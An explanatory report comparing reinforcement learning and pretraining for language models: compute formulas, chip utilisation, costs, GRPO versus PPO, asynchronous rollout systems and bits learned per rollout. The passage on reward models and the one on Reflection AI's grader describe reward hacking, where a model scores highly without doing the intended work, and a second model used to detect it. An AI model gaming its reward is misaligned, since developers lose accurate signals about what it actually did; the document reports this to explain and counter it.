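# Reinforcement learning and pretraining compared: compute costs, team sizes and scaling trends

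## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and how their compute is counted

Companies train large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both stages adjust the same parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes, and both run on the same kinds of chips. But pretraining uses existing text, while RL requires the model to generate attempts and a grader to score them. This leads to many of the differences in how much computing power ("compute") and how many staff the two stages need.

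Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model that Microsoft pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books and papers. The company then trained it with RL for thousands of steps on science and mathematics problems, programming with tools, and helpfulness and safety.

### A sentence and a coding task

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Given the first six words of "She poured the tea into the cup", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 200,000 of them in Microsoft's model. If "cup" gets 25%, the loss for that prediction is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, or 1.39. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make "cup" more likely; at 50%, the loss would be 0.69. This happens at every position in the text, and nobody has to label the data because the text already contains the next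 word. The average loss on text held back from training is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. The resulting model, called a base model, has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of code, but it has only been trained to continue documents.

Now suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, and the grader is a program that runs the function on a few test lists. The model writes 16 complete attempts, or rollouts. They differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Say four rollouts pass every test and score 1, and the other twelve score 0. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, gives the rule for turning such scores into a training signal:

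advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing rollout gets +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the passing rollouts more probable and those of the failing rollouts less so. The model learns only from which of its own attempts passed, without seeing a reference answer. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the scores are identical and the group contributes nothing, as Wolfe points out in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*. This kind of RL therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. For its first reasoning model, DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. Each rollout was limited to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later.

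Between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL), developers often train the model to imitate example answers. This step uses the same calculations as pretraining, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. "Post-training" covers both this step and RL, and published figures for post-training often do not separate the two.

### Preferences, checkable answers and long tasks

RL on language models began with human taste as the grader. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank the outputs of its GPT-3 model. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as scores for RL. The contractors came to prefer the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with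 175 billion. RL was cheap at this point. By OpenAI's own figures the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of it, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, which is less than 2%. (A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 arithmetic operations.)

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model trained against it for long enough learns to exploit its errors. This is called reward hacking, and it means the model gets a high score without doing the intended work. In one DeepSeek experiment, the reward kept rising while the model's results on competitive programming fell. DeepSeek used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of RL.

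With machine-checkable rewards, a program compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests, as in the median example. DeepSeek used only such rules to train the model on reasoning, because its researchers had found learned reward models too easy to exploit at scale. These rules suit a narrower range of tasks, since a program can check a sum but can't easily test whether an essay is good.

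*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the older kind of RL as a single-step decision, in which the model receives one prompt, gives one response and gets one score. In agentic RL, which involves longer tasks, the model acts, its surroundings change, and it observes part of the result and acts again, perhaps hundreds of times before it receives a score. To fix a bug, it might search the files, run the program, edit a line and run the tests again. This requires an environment, meaning the instructions, software, files and tools that make up the task. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces Microsoft's data from one day of a production run, in which the median software-engineering rollout lasted 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with 7 minutes and one turn for mathematics and science.

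These categories overlap. A bug fix, for example, is a long task and usually a machine-checkable one. A single developer will also use all of the categories. Microsoft trained separate specialist models for reasoning, agentic coding, and helpfulness and safety, then consolidated them into one.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Researchers measure training compute in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. For pretraining the standard estimate is

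compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

and it goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The 6 comes from counting what happens to one parameter as the model processes one token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the parameter multiplies an incoming number and the chip adds the product to a running sum. That makes 2 operations. The backward pass carries the error from the output back through the layers, and it costs about twice as much, for a reason that *CWM* (2025), the report on an open model for code, sets out. Each layer needs to know how the loss would change with its parameters, so that training can adjust them. It also needs to know how the loss would change with its inputs, so that the error can travel on to the layer before. Each of these calculations is about as large as the forward pass, which adds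 4 operations to the first 2.

For a model with 40 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOPs

The word "active" matters because most large models are now mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for each token. The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, close to the worked example. Microsoft's model, with about 35 billion active parameters out of roughly a trillion, comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs for its main pretraining phase.

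The formula omits attention, the mechanism by which each token uses information from earlier ones. Attention's compute per token grows with the length of the text, and *CWM* gives it as 6 × text length × model width × number of layers. For a hypothetical model of the size above, with a width of 7,000 and 60 layers, attention adds about 8% to the compute at 8,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, it would use more compute than everything else combined. Designers can reduce this by limiting how far back attention reaches. In Microsoft's model, five out of six attention layers cover only 512 tokens. Still, the simple formula is safest for short texts, and it needs changing for RL because the model must first generate the tokens it will learn from.

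### FLOPs, chip-hours and dollars

A FLOP count leaves out how long the job took and what anyone paid for it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, convert one into the other like this:

chip-hours = FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOPs per second × utilisation × 3,600)

dollars = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves, and it is where the two stages part ways. For Nvidia's H800 chip, with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOPs per second, Denain and Wu assume 15–35% in pretraining. For RL they assume much less, though their article gives two different ranges, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. These are informed guesses. Their effect on the worked example is large all the same:

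| Utilisation | Chip-hours for 3.6 × 10^24 FLOPs | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.9 million | $5.8 million |
| 15% | 6.7 million | $13.5 million |
| 5% | 20.2 million | $40.4 million |

A training stage that accounts for a tenth of the FLOPs can take far more than a tenth of the chip-hours. RL's reported share of training therefore depends on whether it is measured in FLOPs or chip-hours.

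DeepSeek disclosed that pretraining its V3 model took 2.664 million H800-hours, which would cost $5.3 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That implies a utilisation of about 35% measured against the chip's 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, and utilisation was only 23% measured against the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu use.

A design that needs more FLOPs can still take less time to train. Microsoft compared its chosen architecture with a variant that had experts in every layer. To match the variant's results, the chosen design needed 3% more FLOPs but 18% less training time on Microsoft's chips.

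Chip-hours on different chips aren't directly comparable either, because some chips are faster than others. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. That is 54 to 60 million chip-hours, about twenty times DeepSeek's figure, but on an older and slower chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, classes the resulting compute estimate for GPT-4 as speculative, meaning it could be wrong by a factor of about 30 in either direction.

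All of these numbers describe the final training run, which produces the released model. R&D compute also includes small-scale experiments, abandoned attempts and the generation of training data. DeepSeek states that its total excludes earlier research and trial runs, but people can easily omit this when they quote the price. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only a tenth of it going to final runs. This matters for RL because a developer could spend far more on the experiments that made an RL run work than on the final run itself.

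Inference compute, which is used to run the finished model for its users, is counted separately from training compute and grows with every answer. Inference needs only the forward pass, about 2 FLOPs per active parameter per token, so the model in the worked example would match its pretraining compute after serving 45 trillion tokens, three times what it trained on. Because total inference compute can exceed training compute, developers have a reason to train a small model for longer than would otherwise be efficient. Microsoft did so deliberately, using 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter, compared with 100 to 200 in its architecture experiments. Generating rollouts during RL involves the same computation as inference, but it counts as training compute.

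### From GPT-1 to reasoning models

Until 2023, nearly all the growth in training compute was in pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues had found in experiments that loss falls predictably as compute rises, by about 11% for each tenfold increase when model size and data are kept in balance. This scaling law made very large runs a reasonable bet. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that OpenAI increased pretraining compute about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. OpenAI increased it another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it soon retired.

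In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. Accuracy rose steadily with the amount of RL, and OpenAI wrote that the limits on scaling RL "differ substantially" from those on scaling pretraining, but did not explain how.

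DeepSeek published a working method in January 2025. It trained the V3 base model with RL alone, using no example solutions, and raised its accuracy on the same competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The RL used about 4% as many chip-hours as the base model's pretraining.

Post-training's share of compute has grown since. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training on a single base model, GPT-4o. Lambert cites SemiAnalysis' estimate that pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%. The estimate was made outside the two companies, is partly a projection, and covers whole companies rather than final training runs.

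RL is often said to need larger engineering teams than pretraining. This is somewhat plausible because pretraining text already exists and only has to be collected, while someone has to build every RL environment and grader. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* also says that scaling up post-training takes a lot of testing, as well as data that takes time to design. But slow work doesn't necessarily require many people, and a laboratory may buy its environments from outside or have models write them.

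The other claim, that trends in compute favour RL, can mean either that developers are giving RL a growing share of their chips or that each additional chip-hour improves a model more in RL than in pretraining. The first could be true without the second if developers had run short of good text for pretraining.

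## Where the compute goes in reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the chips repeatedly process batches of existing text and adjust the model's weights. Reinforcement learning (RL) does the same with text that the model first has to write itself, called rollouts. In published measurements, writing the rollouts usually takes at least half of the training time.

### One training step

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup, which researchers at Meta and several universities used to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Some of the chips only generate rollouts, and the rest only update the weights. At each step, a program picks 48 problems and the generating chips write 16 rollouts for each, 768 in total. A rollout can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution.

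*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. The researchers treated sampling compute as problems per step × rollouts per problem × number of steps, and spent about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips testing different ways of dividing it. In one series of tests, 512 rollouts per problem remained the best choice even when they tried 2,048.

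Tools and graders also use compute. In agentic tasks, a sandbox (an isolated computer set up for that rollout) runs the model's commands and returns the output. Most environments run on servers without AI chips, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025). But some grading needs AI chips because a model does it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection AI, 2026), on an open-weight model with 23.4 billion active parameters, describes a second model that checked coding rollouts for reward hacking after they had passed their tests. If it found any, the rollout lost its credit for a correct solution.

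The training procedure then compares the rollouts within each group. Most open developers do this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek's R1. As in the median example, a rollout's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a share p of the group passes with a score of 1 and the rest fail with 0, each passing rollout has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failing one has −√(p/(1 − p)). A single pass among 16 attempts therefore gets +3.87, and the 15 failures get −0.26 each.

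The model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails, because the update multiplies each token's contribution by its rollout's advantage, and in such a group every advantage is zero. This can waste a lot of compute. With groups of 16, a model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail every attempt in 85% of groups, and a model that solves it 99% of the time will pass every attempt just as often. At a success rate of 50%, only about one group in 33,000 would all pass or all fail. Developers can drop such groups before the update, as Khatri and colleagues do, but generating them has already used compute. The supply of tasks at the right difficulty therefore affects how much compute RL needs.

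To update the weights, the training chips process the remaining rollouts much as they would process pretraining text. The procedure weights each token by its rollout's advantage and by a ratio:

ratio = the token's probability under the current weights ÷ its probability when the model generated it

Suppose the model gave a token a 10% chance when writing the rollout and would now give it 12%. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.2, and training uses it to correct for the change in the model since the rollout. Training procedures cap or discard extreme ratios so that a few odd tokens can't change the model too much.

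Finally, the training chips send the new weights to the generating chips. Reflection AI copies them directly from the training chips' memory, and an update takes 12 seconds for a model with 501 billion total parameters.

### Ten FLOPs per parameter per token

Let N be the number of active parameters. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2N FLOPs. The update takes a forward and a backward pass, or 6N FLOPs per token, as in pretraining.

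Many systems add another forward pass, for a further 2N, to recompute the token probabilities used in the ratio. They do this because generation and training use different software, which can produce slightly different probabilities from the same weights. RL is sensitive to these differences. Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated ceiling on their model's pass rate from 52% to 61% by computing the final layer at higher precision.

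The total is 10N with the recomputation and 8N without it. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, a study from the data company Scale AI, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) skip the recomputation and use the probabilities that the generating software recorded. The system in *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) adds a pass through a reference model, which brings the total to 12N.

The earlier example was a model with 40 billion active parameters that took 3.6 × 10^24 FLOPs to pretrain. At 10N, each rollout token takes 4 × 10^11 FLOPs, so RL would match the pretraining compute after

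3.6 × 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^11) = 9 × 10^12 tokens

That is 9 trillion tokens, or 300 million rollouts of 30,000 tokens each. DeepSeek used 5.3 million rollouts to train its first reasoning model, less than 2% of that number.

Reflection AI came much closer. By the standard formula, its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, and the company generated over 100 million rollouts in post-training. More than 80 million of these came from its production RL jobs, and the rest came from work such as trial runs and a later stage that merged two specialist models. But the number of rollouts is a poor guide to FLOPs unless their average length is also known.

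The 10N figure leaves out several things. At 30,000 tokens, full attention would add about 30% to the hypothetical model's compute. Agentic tasks also involve tokens that the model reads but doesn't write, such as error messages and file contents, and these need a forward pass too. Reflection AI's system reused stored results for more than 94% of its input, but for much of the run it still processed more new input tokens than it generated. One reason is that after each change of weights, it recomputed the earlier part of every unfinished rollout at the next turn. But rollouts from groups with identical scores need no update, so their tokens take only 2N to 4N.

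### Why generation is slow on the same chips

A chip training on existing text can process thousands of tokens at once because it already has them all. When it generates text, it has to finish each token before starting the next, and it must read the active weights from memory for each one. Chips can do arithmetic much faster than they can read memory.

Nvidia's H100, for example, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOPs per second at 16-bit precision and can read about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, which works out to about 295 FLOPs per byte. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so the chip could do about 590 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one parameter, but generating a token takes only two FLOPs per parameter. If the chip generated one rollout at a time, it would therefore use about 0.3% of its peak speed.

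The remedy is to generate many rollouts at once, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. In theory, 295 rollouts would keep the arithmetic units busy. But each rollout has its own key–value (KV) cache, which stores attention results for its earlier tokens, and the chip also has to read this cache for every new token. As the rollouts get longer, the caches grow and fewer fit in memory.

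Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches. In Reflection AI's model, each token passes through 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so with 295 rollouts each expert would handle only about nine tokens at a time.

The chip-time estimates below assume that the training passes reach 40% utilisation and generation reaches 5%. The 40% is optimistic, because *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as a target for training and Reflection AI reached 21% in pretraining. Chip time is relative to pretraining on one token, which takes 6N FLOPs at 40% utilisation.

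| Part of the step | FLOPs per token | Assumed utilisation | Relative chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2N | 5% | 2.67 |
| Recomputing probabilities | 2N | 40% | 0.33 |
| Weight update | 6N | 40% | 1.00 |
| Total | 10N | | 4.00 |

On these assumptions, a rollout token takes four times as much chip time as a pretraining token. Generation accounts for a fifth of the FLOPs but two-thirds of the time.

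In the worked example, pretraining would take 2.5 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100. RL with the same number of FLOPs would take 6.1 million. If the developer matched chip-hours instead of FLOPs, it could generate only 3.75 trillion rollout tokens, or 125 million rollouts.

Published compute figures can also leave out generation. *Planner-R1* (2025) notes that VERL, an open-source framework for RL, reports utilisation only for the weight update. A total based on that figure would miss 40% of the FLOPs in the table and 75% of the chip time.

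### How good is the 5% assumption?

The general formula for a 10N step is

relative chip time = 4/3 + (training utilisation ÷ generation utilisation) ÷ 3

so the result depends heavily on how fast generation runs, and reported values differ by a factor of more than 20. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), which describes a tool for planning inference systems, uses 30% for token generation on an H100, a constant based on published benchmarks. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports measurements of 3% to 10% for small audio-language models on one H100.

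Wei and colleagues measured generation speed during actual RL rollouts, in which a 4-billion-parameter model carried out command-line tasks. Each H100 generated 1,583 tokens per second, including time spent waiting for the sandbox, which is about 1.3% of the chip's peak computing speed.

| Generation utilisation | Basis | Chip time per token, relative to pretraining | Share spent on generation |
|---|---|---|---|
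| 30% | Constant in *Simulate Before You Scale* | 1.8 | 25% |
| 10% | Highest figure for the audio-language models | 2.7 | 50% |
| 5% | Assumption | 4.0 | 67% |
| 1.3% | Command-line rollouts of Wei and colleagues | about 12 | 89% |

None of these measurements comes from a frontier model, and results from small models may not hold for large ones. The share of time that RL systems spend on generation is a better check because several groups have reported it. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, reports 50–80% of each step. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of nearly 70%, and Wei and colleagues estimate about 80% for GRPO on their command-line tasks.

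The 5% assumption gives a share of 67%, which lies within this range. If the training passes run as efficiently as pretraining, a rollout token takes 2.7 times as much chip time as a pretraining token at a share of 50%, and 6.7 times as much at 80%. Four times is therefore a reasonable central guess, though the figure for a given developer could easily be three or seven.

### Waiting for the longest rollout

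Some of the time attributed to generation is idle time. In the simplest kind of RL system, the chips generate a whole batch, update the weights and start again, so each step waits for its longest rollout. Hu and colleagues found that the longest 1% of responses were more than ten times the median length, both on a public set of mathematics problems and in Meituan's production runs.

Rollout times vary even more on agentic tasks. Reflection AI's median rollout took 12 minutes, but about 2% took over an hour, and about one training step in five included a rollout of more than six hours. At that rate, a batch of 768 rollouts would include about 15 that last over an hour, so nearly every step would take at least an hour, even though half of the rollouts would finish within 12 minutes.

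Adding chips doesn't solve this, because each rollout's tokens must still be generated one after another. Machines that finish early sit idle, and those still running become less efficient because they read all the active weights to produce tokens for just a few rollouts.

Hu and colleagues argue against dropping the slowest rollouts, because the longest ones often contain the reasoning most worth learning from and dropping them biases the comparison within each group. Reflection AI accepted some of this loss by setting deadlines for different types of task and discarding the rollouts that missed them.

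Tools cause further delays. In Wei and colleagues' command-line tasks, the sandbox took 2.6 seconds per turn and rollouts averaged 26 to 30 turns, so a typical rollout spent more than a minute waiting for the sandbox. The chip can work on other rollouts in the meantime, but only if their caches fit in its memory.

### Asynchronous training

Asynchronous systems keep generating rollouts while the weights change. This fills much of the idle time, but the model that generated a rollout is out of date by the time the rollout reaches the training chips. The probability ratio partly corrects for this, though less reliably as the difference between the old and new versions grows.

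Khatri and colleagues chose a design in which the generating chips receive new weights as soon as the weights are ready, then continue their unfinished rollouts. One rollout can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the model. This design reached about the same final performance as generating each batch under fixed weights, but used less compute. The researchers also varied how many updates the training chips could get ahead of the generating chips, and a limit of eight worked best.

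Reflection AI used a similar design at a much larger scale, with up to 1,920 chips for training, 8,576 for generation and 110,000 rollouts in progress at once. Generation used 82% of the chips, close to the highest shares of time spent on generation in other systems. On average, tokens were five updates old when the model learned from them.

Meituan's DORA system runs several versions of the model at the same time, and each rollout finishes under the version that started it. DORA can therefore move an unfinished rollout and its cache to another machine without recomputing the earlier tokens. As old versions finish their rollouts, DORA reassigns their machines to the newest version.

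In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model on 128 chips, DORA processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as a synchronous system. But it was only 1.11 times as fast as a system that pauses long rollouts and resumes them under new weights, so most of the gain came from removing the wait for the longest rollouts.

On 4,096 chips, with a model of roughly 500 billion parameters, the rollout stage ran 3.6 times as fast as in Meituan's synchronous system on mathematics and tool-assisted reasoning, and up to 6.2 times as fast on agentic tasks. These figures cover only the rollout stage. If generation originally took 50–80% of the step's time and nothing else changed, making it 6.2 times as fast would make the whole step 1.7 to 3 times as fast.

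It is less clear how much the outdated rollouts harm learning. In a 100-step test, Hu and colleagues found that DORA earned about the same reward as synchronous training, while the system that resumed rollouts under new weights ended with a lower reward. Khatri and colleagues saw no such loss with a similar approach. The two groups used different models and training rules, and Hu and colleagues were testing their own system against rivals, so the results don't settle which design is better.

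Asynchronous systems can still leave chips idle. *ReFlow* (2026) notes that the training chips may have to wait until enough rollouts have arrived to fill a batch. In the system in *Avalon-M1* (2026), every chip switches between generation and training instead of being assigned to one of them. At each switch to training, the system has to move the caches of unfinished rollouts into ordinary computer memory. If that memory fills up, the system drops some caches and recomputes them later. Engineers have to build and maintain these systems, which adds to the staff that RL needs.

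### Spending compute on a critic

GRPO adds its own delay, because the training chips can't use a rollout until enough others in its group have finished. Reflection AI found that version differences between rollouts in the same group were the largest source of outdated tokens.

An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final score from any point in a rollout, so it doesn't need groups. If the predicted chance of success rises from 30% to 70% when the model finds the cause of a bug, PPO can give extra credit to the tokens that led there, whereas GRPO gives every token in the rollout the same advantage. But the critic takes compute to train, and its mistakes can push the updates in the wrong direction.

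Wei and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs. Most of these used small networks on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pendulum, and 96 used language models. The table gives average scores on two command-line benchmarks after 200 updates. Before training, the model scored 18.0%.

| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO with light use of the critic's predictions |
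|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% |

PPO with 128 rollouts per update did about as well as GRPO with 512, and took an estimated 91 chip-hours instead of 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 hours of preliminary critic training that all the PPO runs shared, but PPO would still use much less compute with them included. With 2,048 rollouts per update, the methods tied and GRPO needed 18–29% less compute.

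The researchers explain this reversal with a formula for how closely an update points in the direction that would improve the score fastest:

expected agreement ≈ c ÷ √(1 + ν/B)

Here B is the number of rollouts per update and ν measures the random noise in the estimate. The constant c is the agreement that unlimited rollouts would give, where 1 is perfect agreement. A critic lowers the noise, but errors in its predictions can also lower c, and extra rollouts can't correct that.

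In an invented example, GRPO has a c of 1 and a ν of 4,000, while PPO has a c of 0.9 and a ν of 1,000. With 128 rollouts, PPO's agreement is 0.30 and GRPO's is 0.18. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 12,000 rollouts.

Noise also grows with the length of the task. In one simulated task, GRPO's ν rose from 144 to 4,032 as the number of actions went from 5 to 200. The language-model results fit this pattern. GRPO caught up with similar versions of PPO at 256 to 1,024 rollouts per update on mathematics, but only at 2,048 on the longer command-line tasks.

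These results don't show which method would need less compute for a frontier model. The command-line comparison used one small model and a single training run per setting, and the researchers tested their explanation of the reversal only on the control tasks. Frontier developers can run large batches, which favours GRPO, but their tasks are longer and their rollouts take more compute, which favours a critic. Patel and AJ expected in 2025 that the large laboratories would keep using variants of PPO, and mentioned that these laboratories have fewer compute constraints. In Wei and colleagues' tests, however, the critic was an advantage when compute was scarce.

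## How much a model can learn from each unit of compute

A rollout token takes roughly four times as much chip time as a pretraining token, but the difference in how much the model can learn from each may be far larger. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford made this argument in an October 2025 essay on the inefficiency of RL for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He compared RL and pretraining by the information the model gets from each, measured in bits.

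### Bits per token in pretraining

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, seeing an event that had probability p gives

information = −log₂(p) bits

so unlikely events are more informative. Pretraining loss is the same quantity calculated with natural logarithms. When the model gave "cup" a 25% chance, the loss of 1.39 was equal to 2 bits, and at 50% it would be 1 bit.

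An untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability of coming next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, seeing the correct one provides about 16 bits of information. The average falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and it falls further as the model learns to use the context. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

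As a check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about 10^12 parameters, which could store 3 × 10^13 bits, and was trained on about 10^13 tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. The check is loose because storage is only an upper limit on what the model learned. Some of the 3 bits are also unlearnable, since no amount of training lets a model predict a stranger's phone number.

### At most one bit per rollout

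In RL the model writes the text itself, so with a pass/fail grader only the score brings in anything new about the task. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, put the useful information from k rollouts at k times the entropy of the score. For a pass rate p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Each term is the probability of a result multiplied by the information that result gives.

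| Pass rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a failure | Average bits per rollout | Rollouts per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 | 12 |

At a pass rate of 1%, a pass is very informative, but 99 rollouts in 100 fail and teach the model almost nothing. H reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 50%, the only point where its slope, log₂((1 − p)/p), is zero. H is symmetric around that point, so a 99% pass rate is as uninformative as a 1% pass rate. Training a model from fairly reliable to very reliable therefore takes a lot of compute.

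The formula doesn't depend on the length of the rollout. The 16 attempts at the median function, with a pass rate of 25%, gave at most 13 bits in total, and that limit would be the same if each attempt had been a hundred times longer.

Actual runs can fall well below one bit per rollout. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports a test of a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 programming problems in which 83% of rollouts scored zero. If the model had passed 17% of the time on every problem, it would have averaged 0.66 bits per rollout. But a model that always solved 17% of the problems and never solved the others would have the same pass rate and learn nothing. Most models fall between these two cases.

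The formula also helps explain why pretraining comes first. Suppose the right answer is a single token to which the model assigns a 1 in 100,000 chance. The model gets 16.6 bits from a text containing that answer. If it guesses instead and a grader marks the guess right or wrong, it gets 0.00018 bits on average, about 90,000 times less. If the model assigns the right answer a 50% chance, it gets one bit either way.

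### From one bit to a factor of a million

The difference per token is

ratio = bits per pretraining token × tokens per rollout ÷ bits per rollout

Ord notes that DeepSeek's first reasoning model used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. He therefore assumes at least 10,000 tokens per rollout for early reasoning models, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For longer tasks, he uses an evaluation by METR, a group that tests AI models, which let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including input. o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 1.5 hours. Ord guesses that each of these tasks took about a million output tokens, so a pass/fail score would give at most one bit per million tokens.

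| Tokens per rollout | Ratio at a 50% pass rate | Ratio at a 1% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 37,000 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 370,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 million | 37 million |

These ratios assume 3 bits per pretraining token. Ord's published range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 is a rounded version of the 50% column. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, also gives a factor of about 1,000 for rollouts of a few thousand tokens.

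Ord assumes that every token takes the same amount of chip time. If a rollout token takes four times as much as a pretraining token, the difference per chip-hour is four times as large as the table shows. But the million-token row is based on a guess about one evaluation, and labs don't publish the length of their RL rollouts.

### Longer rollouts for harder tasks

Harder tasks tend to need longer rollouts, and each rollout still ends in a single score. When Ord wrote, METR estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete, measured in human working time, doubled every seven months. Ord expects RL's disadvantage to grow as developers train models for longer and more independent work.

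Rollouts can also grow during a single training run. In DeepSeek's first reasoning run, the average length rose from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps, or roughly one token per step. Ord has pointed out what this does to the cost. If length is proportional to the number of steps so far, step s costs c × s, and S steps cost

c × (1 + 2 + … + S) ≈ c × S² ÷ 2

Compute therefore grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If rollouts stayed the same length, it would allow 100 times as many. Attention can make this worse, because the compute it needs grows with the square of the rollout length, as *Reasoning Cache* (2026) points out. If attention accounted for nearly all the compute, 100 times the compute would allow only about 4.6 times the steps.

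The growth in rollout length affects the scaling trend more than the million-fold ratio does. If RL were a million times less efficient throughout training, each gain would take a million times more compute, but a tenfold increase in compute would still add as much as before. As rollouts get longer, each tenfold increase adds less. If performance rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in the number of steps, and rollout length grows in proportion to that number, a tenfold increase in compute yields half the gain it would at constant length. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, also finds weak returns in benchmark results, though Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data thin.

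Some of the growth in response length seems unavoidable. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports that problems requiring deeper proofs took more training steps and tended to produce longer rollouts. But some of it is padding. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) finds that repeated phrases increased with length in 5,824 responses to 26 easy questions.

Completion length can fall as a model improves. In one run in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), the average reward rose from 0.14 to 0.51 while the average completion shrank from 6,867 tokens to 5,034. The method in *Reasoning Cache* keeps each training rollout short and uses summaries to carry the reasoning forward. The square-root relationship is therefore a reasonable expectation when nobody controls length, but developers can do better.

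### How a few bits can change a model so much

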